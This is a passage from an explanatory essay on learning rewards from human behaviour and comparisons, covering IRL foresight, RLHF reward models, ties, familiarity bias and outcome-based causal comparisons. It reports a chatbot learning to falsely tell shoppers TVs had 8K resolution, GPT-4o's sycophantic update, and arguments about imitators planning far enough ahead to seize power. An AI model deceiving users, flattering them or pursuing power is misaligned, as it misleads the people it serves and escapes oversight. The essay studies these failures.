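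Large rewards that cancel out can magnify a tiny error in the discount factor. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.91 and the learner's is 0.90. Adding 1,000 to one action's reward and subtracting 1,099 one step later makes almost no difference to the demonstrator. To the learner, it makes the action look better by about 11, enough to outweigh a prize of 2.

These are worst cases. A learner that prefers small rewards, or that already knows some of them, probably wouldn't propose 1,000 points of reward followed by 1,099 points of punishment. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the learned reward, and more accurate models reduced those errors. So the theorems are a good reason not to rely on an unrestricted reward function, but they don't show how large the error will be in a typical application.

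The assumption about discounting still deserves more attention than it usually gets. Skalse and Abate point out that reinforcement learning researchers tend to choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to tell afterwards which factor produced a given policy.

### Separating preferences from beliefs

A wrong assumption about where actions lead can have the same effect as a wrong assumption about foresight. The demonstrator at the fork may not look five steps ahead, or may look all the way to the end and wrongly believe that neither branch has a prize. They may also know about the prize but not care about anything that far in the future, or care about it but dislike going left by exactly enough to cancel it out. In all four cases, the demonstrator would go each way half the time.

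A system meant to help should treat these cases differently. It should go left for someone who doesn't see the prize or has a false belief about it. For someone who really doesn't care about distant rewards or dislikes going left, the branches are equally good. The learner therefore has to determine whether ignoring the future is this person's mistake or their preference, which the even split doesn't show. Experiments that bring a consequence within the person's view can help separate some of these explanations.

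Rawat and Rust explain the general problem by counting unknowns. In an environment with ten states and two actions in each, ten probabilities, one per state, fully describe someone's behaviour. But there are 201 unknowns behind that behaviour: 20 rewards, 180 independent probabilities for the person's beliefs about where actions lead, and a discount factor. Many combinations of these unknowns will produce the same ten probabilities.

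Economists often remove beliefs from this list by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and it is false for somebody at the fork who thinks neither branch has a prize. They also describe work showing that behaviour can reveal the discount factor under rational expectations and certain restrictions on rewards. Another result they cite is that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both the rewards and the discount factors. Some predictions about behaviour after a change of policy are reliable even when preferences remain uncertain.

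In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann studied a learner that tries to infer both a person's preferences and their way of making decisions from behaviour alone. Skalse and Abate recount that the pair proved that preferring the simplest overall explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some useless explanations are always available. For example, a person who maximizes a reward behaves exactly like one who minimizes the negative of that reward. The second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first, but a system that accepted it and tried to help would do the opposite of what the person wanted.

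Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), reviewing earlier work in *Supervised Reward Inference*, note that people nevertheless seem to have little trouble recognizing and allowing for each other's mistakes. This is consistent with the impossibility results, because people start with many assumptions about what others want, know and tend to overlook. A learner needs some assumptions of this kind too.

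Knowing the goal doesn't remove all the ambiguity. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. Observers know what the system is trying to maximize, and it correctly predicts how each treatment affects patients' blood pressure and disease. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The researchers construct two sets of beliefs the system could hold that fit all the earlier observations but favour different treatments for the new patients.

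Without the observations, an observer would know only that the system's estimate of the second treatment's advantage lies between −1 and 1. The observations narrow that range to −0.4 to 0.8, which still includes both positive and negative values, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. In other cases, Bellot and colleagues' formula rules out some choices, which may be enough if those are the dangerous ones.

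### Learning how far people look ahead

One way to supply the missing assumptions is to watch people in tasks where the rewards are known. Schwarzer and colleagues collect many such tasks and train two neural networks together. The first summarizes the recorded behaviour in a task, and the second uses the summary to predict the reward in any state. The training minimizes the difference between predicted and true rewards, without specifying how people plan. With enough data and a suitable network, the predictions become as accurate as the recorded behaviour allows.

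At the fork, this approach would avoid the main error of ordinary IRL. Suppose the prize of 2 is on the left in 90% of the training tasks and on the right in the rest, and that demonstrators always split evenly. The predictions that minimize squared error are then 1.8 for the end of the left branch and 0.2 for the end of the right. The system would go left because it learned that prizes are usually there, and would correctly ignore the demonstrators' choices. If the prize were on each side equally often, both predictions would be 1. An engineer who saw only these averages could still conclude that the branches were worth the same, when in fact one has the prize and the system doesn't know which.

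On an existing test of learning from flawed behaviour in simulated robot tasks, the method inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations permitted, even when the demonstrators performed very badly. It mainly requires that people in the new task behave the same way as people in the training tasks. Somebody also has to know the true rewards in the training tasks, including any that arrive late. For the nurse, that would mean already having antibody results from comparable treatments.

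In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) try to infer how far ahead people look when their rewards are unknown. They let foresight vary from moment to moment because earlier experiments found that people plan less deeply under time pressure and may stop considering a sequence of moves once it involves a large loss. They also cite a large study of route choice in which a model with a fixed limit of ten steps predicted routes at least as well as one with no limit.

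Their method extends adversarial IRL. It learns a single reward function and several policies, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps h. After this training, another network, called the router, learns how to mix the policies in each state so as to best predict what people did:

π(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) × π_h(a | s)

Here π_h is the policy that looks h steps ahead, and p(h | s) is the weight the router gives it in state s. Kim and colleagues interpret these weights as a measure of how far ahead the person is looking.

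The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, 52 people guided a pedestrian across a road within 30 seconds, and the policies looked 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway, and the policies looked between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds ahead. On street layouts and traffic scenarios kept out of training, the model's most probable action matched the person's 64.7% of the time in the pedestrian task, compared with 54.9% for standard adversarial IRL. On the highway, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%.

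These are substantial improvements, but they don't prove that people differed in foresight. A mixture of four policies, with weights fitted directly to people's actions, is more flexible than a single policy and might predict better for that reason alone. Questionnaires that weren't used in training provide better evidence. One measure of inferred foresight correlated with self-reported anxiety, and another with motor impulsivity, a tendency to act without thinking. But each task had only about 50 people, so other researchers should repeat these tests before anyone relies on the results.

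The method relies on assumptions to separate preferences from planning. It requires the same reward function at every planning depth, removes the potential-shaping term that standard adversarial IRL includes, and assumes that the mixture of depths depends only on the current state. The reward it learned was consistent with the one from standard adversarial IRL, so the main gain was in predicting people's actions, with less evidence of a change in the preferences it inferred.

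It also uses a milder form of limited foresight than the one at the fork. Each policy has a learned estimate of the value beyond its h steps. With an accurate estimate, even a policy that looked only two steps ahead would go left. None of the policies represents a demonstrator who ignores everything beyond their horizon, so the method might have to attribute the even split to something else.

### Whether a system should look further than the person

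Once a learner has a model of someone's foresight, engineers can use it to reproduce the person's limits or to remove them. At the fork, removing them would improve the result if the learner knew about the prize. But a system might also remove them when nobody intended it to.

In 2019, AI researcher David Krueger raised the worry that a system trained to imitate people might learn to plan further ahead than they do. Much of human behaviour comes from planning, so the system may learn to plan too, though probably not by exactly the same process. If people plan only a certain distance ahead, the system might learn a version without that limit. Krueger feared that such a planner could be dangerous, because many long-term goals are easier to achieve with more power and resources. He was quite uncertain how serious the problem was.

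Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reconstruct his argument in four steps. First, achieving a goal optimally is often a simpler idea than achieving it as a human would. Second, an imitator will therefore sometimes find that optimal planning is the simplest description of what people did. Third, it will then act optimally in similar situations. Fourth, acting optimally usually means taking control of humanity and using all available resources for the goal.

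Cohen and Hutter reject the second and third steps. No human has planned optimally in a sense that includes taking over the world, and even very careful human work is easy to distinguish from such planning. An imitator also has to fit all of its training data, and a model that behaves like a human in most situations but plans optimally in a few special ones would be more complicated than one that always behaves like a human. Engineers could in theory cause trouble by training only on optimal actions, but people generally can't tell which actions those are.

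They also consider whether a system might confuse two explanations that are nearly the same. They answer that training scores each explanation by how well it fits the data, so an advanced system will probably make any small change that would improve the fit.

The fork supports this reply, because 100 evenly split trips are overwhelming evidence against an imitator with full foresight. But the record provides this evidence only because it includes a choice where the limit on foresight matters. If every consequence in the training tasks arrived within four steps, the two imitators would make identical predictions, so no amount of such data could distinguish them. The training method might then favour the version without a limit, because that version has one less detail to specify.

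Cohen and Hutter's argument is therefore more convincing for a system trained on a wide range of human behaviour, which should include many short-sighted choices, than for one trained on a few short tasks. Even a system trained on a few short tasks could look further ahead than a person without coming close to trying to take over the world.

Deliberately extending the system's foresight beyond the demonstrator's creates a different problem, because the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't constrain the learned rewards beyond their horizon, and a more far-sighted system will take those rewards into account. Suppose the learner has modelled the demonstrator's foresight correctly but mistakenly places a prize of 3 at the end of the right branch. The demonstrator's recorded choices at the fork don't contradict this. A system that kept the demonstrator's horizon would still go each way half the time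 and earn 0.59 on average, while one that looked all the way to the end would go right on every trip and earn 0.

Cohen and Hutter's defence also applies only to pure imitation. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) examine systems that start from an imitator and then learn to maximize a reward, with a penalty for departing too far from what the imitator would do. They say that all the leading language models of the time worked this way, and argue that the penalty can fail to prevent bad behaviour when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor.

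## Comparing two options that look equal

The rewards used to train such language models have come largely from people comparing pairs of answers, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Comparison may help with arbitrary picks, because an engineer can show both options to someone who would otherwise have taken one without thinking. But that person, the judge, can only report differences that they see or expect.

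### How a reward model learns from judgments

Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes how engineers usually turn such comparisons into rewards. A *reward model*, typically a neural network, assigns a reward to each step of a recorded clip, and the sum of these rewards is the clip's score R. The model predicts that a judge will prefer clip A to clip B with probability

P(A) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

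This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It is the softmax formula for two options at a temperature of 1. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the log loss, which for each pair is

−μ log P(A) − (1 − μ) log P(B)

Here μ is 1 if the judge prefers A and 0 if the judge prefers B. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) also let judges say that the clips are the same, and set μ to 0.5 when they do.

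If 100 judgments split evenly between clips A and B, the loss is smallest when both probabilities are 0.5, as it was for the behavioural clone at the fork, so the best fit gives the clips equal scores. A hundred answers of "same" produce the same loss, so the scores are equal whether all 100 people see no difference or 50 strongly prefer A and 50 strongly prefer B.

### What the clip leaves out

Suppose an engineer cuts the two-branch example after four steps and asks judges to compare the clips. Neither clip contains any reward, so both score 0. Judges who consider only what happens in the clips will choose each one half the time, whichever branch leads to the prize. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so no number of comparisons can show which branch that is.

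If the clips run to the end, the totals are 2 and 0. The usual formula doesn't discount rewards within a clip, so judges should prefer left 88% of the time. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for how many comparisons it takes to detect such a preference with 90% probability, at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

Here δ is the distance from an even split. About 18 judgments are enough for the full branches, where δ is 0.38, but no number of judgments is enough for the shortened clips, where δ is 0.

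The reward model correctly gives the shortened clips equal scores, because they contain equal reward. But the comparisons give no information about the reward at the end of each branch, so an engineer would be wrong to treat equal clip scores as evidence that the branches are equally good.

Short clips can also hide which option is better when judges see every reward. Knox and colleagues prove this for judges who never make mistakes. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a robot can finish a task in one step with a penalty of 10, or in two steps with smaller penalties. If the smaller penalties are 4 each, the longer route is better (8 against 10). If they are 6 each, it is worse (12 against 10). When every clip shows a single step, a judge who never makes mistakes always prefers the step with the smaller penalty, so the judgments are the same in both cases. Judges who make softmax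 errors would reveal more, because they choose the worse clip more often when the gap between penalties is small.

### Reward in the clip or regret

So far the judges have compared only the reward inside each clip, called the *partial return*. Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge this way. They describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the scrape reduces the reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

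They propose that people compare *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When the result of every action is certain, the regret of a clip is

V*(start) − [reward in the clip + V*(end)]

where V* is the value of a state if everything goes as well as possible from there. The judge is more likely to prefer the clip with less regret, again by the softmax formula.

To test this, they taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid and asked them to compare short clips of a van. They kept 1,812 judgments from 50 people who showed they understood the task. The average log loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. With small training sets, rewards fitted by the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted by partial return, but with large sets, both always did.

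This is good evidence that people consider where a clip is heading, at least in a game whose rewards they have just learned, but it doesn't show that regret is a fixed feature of human judgment. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) later found that training and the wording of the question can change which account people's answers fit. They also separate regret from a third possibility, that people compare the results they expect after seeing how each clip turned out. This differs from regret when luck is involved. For example, a winning lottery ticket greatly improves your prospects, but buying it may still have been a bad decision.

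At the fork, a judge who knows about the prize can tell the two branches apart even from short clips. Without discounting, the best possible total is 2, so the four-step clip of the left branch has a regret of 0 and the clip of the right branch has a regret of 2. This judge would prefer the left branch 88% of the time, even though the clips don't show the prize.

The regret model describes informed judges better than partial return does, but it leads to a worse conclusion when the judge is short-sighted. Such a judge would still split evenly between the two clips. Under the regret model, an even split implies that the clips have equal regret, and so that the branches are equally good all the way to the end, which is false. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognize good behaviour when they see it, and that this is less true of people with less expertise.

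In the reverse mismatch, judges look ahead but the learner assumes they don't, so it puts the reward in the wrong place. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this error in detail. Van Roy recounts a case from 2017 in which Christiano and colleagues trained a system to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and judges preferred clips that showed progress up the ladder. The system learned that the top of the ladder was rewarding in itself and stalled there.

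A small error in the learned reward can make a system stop just short of its goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 20, the step just before it gives −1, all other steps give 0, and a full round trip takes 100 steps. Going for the goal then earns an average of 0.19 per step. If the learner wrongly gives the step before the goal a reward of 1, because judges liked seeing the system get there, staying at that step forever appears to earn 1 per step, compared with 0.21 for going on to the goal. A system that maximizes the learned reward will stay, and its true reward will be −1 at every step.

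### What happens to ties

Many datasets let judges say that neither option is better. Lee examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4%. It rose to 21.1% for closely matched pairs, where the winner got at most 60% of the decisive votes.

Engineers can discard these ties, count them as half a vote for each side, or prevent them by forcing a choice. Suppose that out of 100 judges, 44 prefer answer A, 36 prefer answer B and 20 see no difference. The table shows the resulting score gap under the Bradley-Terry model.

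| Treatment of the 20 ties | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 44 | 36 | 0.20 |
| Give half a vote to each answer | 54 | 46 | 0.16 |
| Force a choice, and the undecided pick at random | about 54 | about 46 | about 0.16 |
| Force a choice, and the undecided all take B | 44 | 56 | −0.24 |

Discarding ties makes the difference look larger than it is across all the judges. Lee discards them to get a best case, and finds that counting them as half-votes would raise the number of judgments needed for a fairly close comparison from 186 to 300. Forcing undecided judges to choose is riskier, because any habit they share is then counted as a preference, and in the last row that habit reverses the result.

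Lee also warns against treating an inconclusive comparison as evidence that two systems are equally good. If one chatbot wins 56% of the comparisons in a small trial, reliably confirming the difference takes about 731 decisive judgments, and Chatbot Arena typically collects no more than 500 per pair. More votes would solve this problem, but they would not solve the problem at the fork.

Judges still face close calls when they can see an immediate result. On BigCodeArena, where judges can run the programs they compare, 41% of pairs of models were within ten percentage points of an even split. The figure for Chatbot Arena was 17.6%. The two sites compared different models, so the difference doesn't show that running the code made judging harder.

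### Indifference and conflict

A judge can be undecided for different reasons, and the Bradley-Terry model does not distinguish between them. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) illustrates the difference with a runaway trolley. Most people choosing whether to save an old sandwich or a plastic bag have no reason to prefer either, so they are indifferent. Someone choosing whether to save their mother or 1,000 other people may have very strong reasons on both sides and no way to settle between them, which Flanigan and Si call conflict.

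If people forced to choose split evenly in both cases, the model gives each case a score difference of 0. A system that maximizes these scores would let any small extra consideration decide. That is reasonable for the sandwich and the bag. But as in Chang's dessert test, a small improvement, such as saving 1,001 people instead of 1,000, wouldn't settle the conflict.

Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and similar models are a special case of their own model, in which neither indifference nor conflict separately affects behaviour. In their simulations, learners lost accuracy when people resolved indecision in a way that didn't match the learner's assumptions, such as picking at random or following a bias. The losses were large on some measures and modest on others. Learners needed considerably fewer questions when people could report indecision, even if a single answer covered both indifference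 and conflict.

Asking how strongly someone prefers an option can help too. Grillo and Zappalà (2026), in *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation*, simulate a method in which people rank options and put blank cards between them to show the size of each gap. The cards improved accuracy over rankings alone. But the method still treats options a person puts on the same level as equal in value.

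None of these formats reveals that a judge is unknowingly missing something. Knox and colleagues gave people two ways to decline a choice, "same" and "can't tell". A judge who sees two identical four-step clips has good reason to answer "same". A judge would answer "can't tell" only if they suspected that the branches might later diverge, so that answer is a useful warning that the clip may be too short. Knox and colleagues excluded those answers from their data, though they note that other researchers might try to learn from them.

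### How a small bias breaks a tie

When two answers are equally good, something else has to decide between them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that in text it is often familiarity. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to read. The paper represents a judge's reward for an answer y as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

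Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and π₀(y) is the probability that the language model gave answer y before preference training, which serves as a measure of how typical the text is. If the bias α is positive, judges favour the more typical of two equally good answers.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for this bias using 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. The more typical answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which language model measured typicality. But equally correct answers can differ in quality. Some of the typical ones may have been clearer, in which case the raters were right to prefer them.

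The effect of the bias depends on how the model is trained. RLHF usually maximizes

expected reward − β × (average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)))

where π is the new policy, the average is over its answers, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. At the best policy, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Otherwise, moving a little probability from an answer where it is low to one where it is high would improve the total. Solving for π gives

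π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

If all the answers are equally good, r_true is the same for each and cancels out. Only the bias remains, and exp(α log π₀(y)/β) is π₀(y) raised to the power α/β. So

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose the original model gives one of two equally good answers 60% of the time and the other 40%. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. The squares are 0.36 and 0.16, so the trained model gives the first answer 0.36/0.52 = 69% of the time and the second 31%. With an exponent of 5, the split would be 88% to 12%, matching the demonstrator's preference for an immediate prize worth 2.

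The bias behind such a shift can be tiny. If α and β are both 0.1, the familiar answer's score is higher by only 0.1 × log(60/40) = 0.04, and judges would choose it 51% of the time. By Lee's rule, it would take about 26,000 judgments to detect that preference reliably, but training would still turn 60–40 into 69–31. (The published estimates of α can't simply go into this formula, because they use the average log-probability per token and the formula uses that of the whole answer.)

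Without any bias the exponent is 1, so when rewards are equal the model keeps its original 60–40 split. If a system at the fork started out going right 60% of the time, comparisons of the four-step clips would not correct this. A slight preference for the familiar branch could raise the share to 69%, and the average reward would fall from 0.47 to 0.36.

Collecting more judgments doesn't remove the bias, because even a perfect estimate of what judges prefer would include it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point and also shows that further training doesn't always reduce variety. When models learn from example answers instead of comparisons, the variety of their answers can rise or fall towards that of the examples. Users can also recover some variety by asking a model for five answers with their probabilities. In *Verbalized Sampling*'s creative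 writing tests, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, though it can't show which answer is better.

Finished models can be bad at choosing at random. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, told seven models to choose randomly among equivalent options, such as symbols or positions in a picture. They asked each of 200 questions 50 times, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In the worst cases, a model chose the same option 97% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from a random choice among four.

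The study scores randomness from 0 (always the same answer) to 1 (a perfectly even spread). On the English text questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78. In Chinese, Kimi's score dropped to 0.18, so the language of the question can change how a model breaks ties. The study didn't test the same models before preference training, so it can't show how much of this comes from judges' biases. Whatever the cause, a model that always picks the same option replaces many random choices with one fixed choice, which matters if the options turn out not to be equivalent.

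### Judging after the consequences

In most RLHF for language models, the judge compares single answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the difference between the reward and regret accounts largely disappears here. But the short clip is still a problem, because it ends when the answer does. If the answer is advice, its main effects come after the judge has chosen.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of showing judges the consequences of a chatbot's advice before they compared its answers. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers, using a larger language model to play both the shoppers and the judges. In one version, the judge compared the answers right after the conversation. In the other, the judge first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the shopper bought had the required resolution. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose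 during training while the real benefit to shoppers fell. In one example, the chatbot falsely told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution.

They then tested the finished chatbots with 200 people. Each person had a requirement to meet, asked a chatbot about three products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again, and could return their purchase. The benefit score is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

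| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first row is nearly an even split. If the ratings follow bell curves with the spreads that Liang and colleagues report, the worse chatbot would win about 51% of comparisons made before the outcome. After the outcome, the better one would win about 71%. People preferred good advice to bad, but they couldn't tell which they had received until they saw the result.

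The method needs a source of simulated outcomes, though. Liang and colleagues argue that it works even if the outcomes come from the chatbot's own model of the world, because the chatbot then gains nothing by making the judge too optimistic. But the simulation still can't provide facts that nobody has. If a simulator put the prize at the end of each branch equally often, judges who watched to the end would still choose each branch equally often. In the shopping study, the simulator only had to check a product against a list of features, which is much easier than predicting the effects of a vaccination.

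ChatGPT has had a related problem. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update made the model too eager to please, to the point of validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

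The feedback included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, this new signal weakened the influence of other reward models. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it after users responded well in trials comparing versions.

OpenAI's account supports the view that immediate approval can miss later effects. But users' first reactions favoured the worse version rather than splitting evenly, so an engineer looking for ties would have found nothing suspicious. The company also doesn't say how the same users would have rated the same conversations a week later, which would show how much the short-term feedback missed.

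## Learning which choices matter from outcomes

An engineer can also check how the recorded trips ended instead of asking judges. Kang points out that data for inverse reinforcement learning normally contain states, actions and next states but no rewards. If the data for the 100 trips from the fork do include results, they show that the choice matters, because all 50 trips to the left ended with a prize of 2 and all 50 to the right ended with nothing.

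This comparison is trustworthy because the picks were arbitrary. When people choose for good reasons, the cases where they take one option usually differ from the cases where they take the other. Surgeons decide whether to operate partly by how ill a patient is, so a later difference in health between patients who had surgery and those who didn't may have little to do with the surgery. Arbitrary picks are made without such reasons, so they are close to the random assignment used in medical trials. An even split between the options misleads inverse reinforcement learning, but it gives a trial of a given size its most precise comparison.

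### What the record has to include

The comparison works only if the demonstrator took each option at least once, if nothing unrecorded affected both the choice and the result, and if somebody observed the result.

A fixed habit breaks the first condition. A thousand left-arm injections can give an excellent estimate of antibody levels after left-arm injections, but none for the right arm. A second nurse who always uses the right arm could supply the missing data, but the engineer would then have to assume that the two nurses see similar patients and do everything else the same way.

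Even picks that look arbitrary can break the second condition. Suppose it rains on half the trips, and rain lowers the result by 4 on either branch. The demonstrator has no view on which branch is better but goes left on 80% of rainy trips and 20% of dry ones, because of where they shelter beforehand. The overall split is still even, but 80% of the left trips are rainy, so their average result is 2 − 3.2 = −1.2, while the right trips average −0.8. Left looks worse by 0.4 although it is better by 2. An engineer who knows the weather can compare the branches separately for rainy and dry trips, and find that left is better by 2 in both cases. Cues that don't affect the result, as the position of the nurse's chair presumably doesn't, don't bias the comparison.

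The third condition fails if the record stops too soon, as the four-step clips did, or if the training method uses only short pieces of it. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) proves this for a choice much like the one in the two-branch example. If the training windows start after the choice and end before the reward, no method that relies only on them can guarantee finding the better option, even with unlimited data.

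Engineers have good reason to shorten the horizon, because long tasks are hard to learn. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) argues that even with perfect action values, the best action can depend on a distant goal in very complicated ways, and recommends splitting the task into nearer subgoals. Short windows are harmless if together they cover the whole trip and the learner can always tell which branch it is on, because it can then carry the value of the prize back to the fork one step at a time.

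### How many cases it takes

With no other influences on the result, one trip down each branch would settle the matter. Real results vary for many reasons. The usual formula for the number of cases needed per option, at 5% significance and with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

where d is the difference in average results and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For a difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, n is 98, so an engineer needs about 100 cases per option.

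With only 50 trips down each branch, the chance of a significant result is about 52%. But an engineer doesn't need significance when the system must take one of the branches and neither costs more. Choosing the branch with the better average would be right 98% of the time with 50 trips each, and 81% of the time with 10. Going by the demonstrators' picks alone would be right 50% of the time.

If 100 trips each way show no difference, the 95% confidence interval for the gap still runs from about −1.4 to 1.4. Unlike the even split, this result is evidence against a gap of 2, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

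The table shows how the total number of trips grows under less convenient conditions.

| Situation | Trips needed in total |
|---|---|
| Even split, noise with a standard deviation of 5 | 196 |
| Demonstrator goes one way 90% of the time | 545 |
| Demonstrator goes one way 99% of the time | 4,955 |
| Result arrives after 50 steps instead of 5 | 1,962 |
| Each trip contains 20 other picks that matter equally | 353 |
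| Engineer tests 20 picks at once and corrects for it | 373 |

The fourth row assumes that every step adds the same amount of independent noise, so ten times the delay means ten times the variance. In the fifth row, each of the other picks is split evenly and has its own gap of 2, so each adds 1 to the variance. Recording those picks and adjusting for them in the analysis removes most of this extra noise. The last row shows the effect of guarding against false alarms. If none of 20 picks mattered, testing each at the 5% level would still flag one on average.

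The same set of trips can show the effects of all 20 picks, as long as those effects add up. If the effect of one pick depends on the others, there are more than a million combinations, and no realistic record will cover them all. Learning which picks matter in a state that arises on only one trip in ten takes ten times as many trips.

### Near-random doctors

When one person's behaviour varies too little to learn from, differences between people's habits can be used instead. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) uses such differences to study involuntary psychiatric hospitalization in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. An emergency doctor there decides whether someone in a mental health crisis is dangerous enough to hold. The evaluation must happen within two hours of arrival, and the next free doctor takes the most urgent case, so which doctor a patient sees is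 close to random within a given hospital and shift.

The researchers analysed 16,630 first-time evaluations of adults under 65 by 424 doctors. Each doctor had reasons for their decisions, but they differed greatly in how readily they hospitalized people. Doctors at the 5th percentile hospitalized 64% of the patients they evaluated, and doctors at the 95th percentile hospitalized 93%. Forty-six doctors hospitalized everyone. The records of any one of those 46 would be as useless for this purpose as the nurse's thousand left-arm injections, because they show only one choice.

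Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy compare patients who saw stricter doctors with patients who saw more lenient ones, whether or not each patient was hospitalized. Suppose a strict doctor hospitalizes 29 percentage points more patients than a lenient one, and police later charge 0.75 percentage points more of the strict doctor's patients with violent crimes. If the extra hospitalizations caused the whole difference, each one raised the risk of being charged by an average of 0.75/29, or 2.6 percentage points. Their analysis combines many such comparisons between doctors who worked the same shifts.

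The result applies to people whom some doctors would hospitalize and others would release, an estimated 43% of those evaluated. For them, hospitalization raised the chance of a violent crime charge within three months by 2.6 percentage points, from 3.3%. It raised the chance of death by suicide or overdose by 1.0 percentage point, from 1.1%. A direct comparison of hospitalized and released patients found no significant difference in either outcome, probably because doctors hospitalized different kinds of people than they released.

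If these estimates are right, a learner that inferred from the doctors' disagreement that both options were about equally good would be badly wrong. A model trained to imitate the doctors would reproduce their mix of decisions, and a majority vote would usually favour hospitalization, which doctors chose in 78% of cases.

The estimates depend on assumptions that critics dispute. In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, the writer Freddie deBoer doubts that patients see doctors at random and that doctors affect later outcomes only by deciding whether to hospitalize. The study has decent evidence for the first assumption. Patients' recorded traits predicted whether doctors hospitalized them but not how strict their doctor was, though strict and lenient doctors' patients could still differ in unrecorded traits. The second assumption is harder to defend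 because nobody can test it directly. A separate team treats patients in the psychiatric ward, which makes the assumption more plausible, but strict and lenient doctors might talk differently to the people they release. The method also assumes, roughly, that strict doctors would hospitalize any patient a lenient doctor would.

The study's size also limits what it can show. Even a randomized trial would need about 2,500 people in each group to detect a rise in deaths from 1.1% to 2.1%. A study that relies on doctors' habits needs more, because those habits affect who gets treated much less than random assignment does. The researchers summarized their work in Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025). In a reply to a reader there, they say they lack the statistical power to show how effects differ among groups of patients, and they acknowledge that results may differ in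 other counties.

*Opioid-Prescribing Patterns of Emergency Physicians and Risk of Long-Term Use* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients of emergency doctors who prescribed opioids often with patients of those who prescribed them rarely, about 378,000 in all. Within the same hospital, frequent prescribers gave opioids to 24.1% of patients and infrequent prescribers to 7.3%, although the patients were similar. The odds of long-term opioid use were 30% higher among patients of the frequent prescribers. According to a summary by the physician Darius Rastegar, patients of infrequent prescribers did not return more often in the short term with inadequately treated pain. A doctor who looked only at return visits would have missed the later difference in long-term use and seen little reason to prefer either habit.

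### Offline reinforcement learning and cloning

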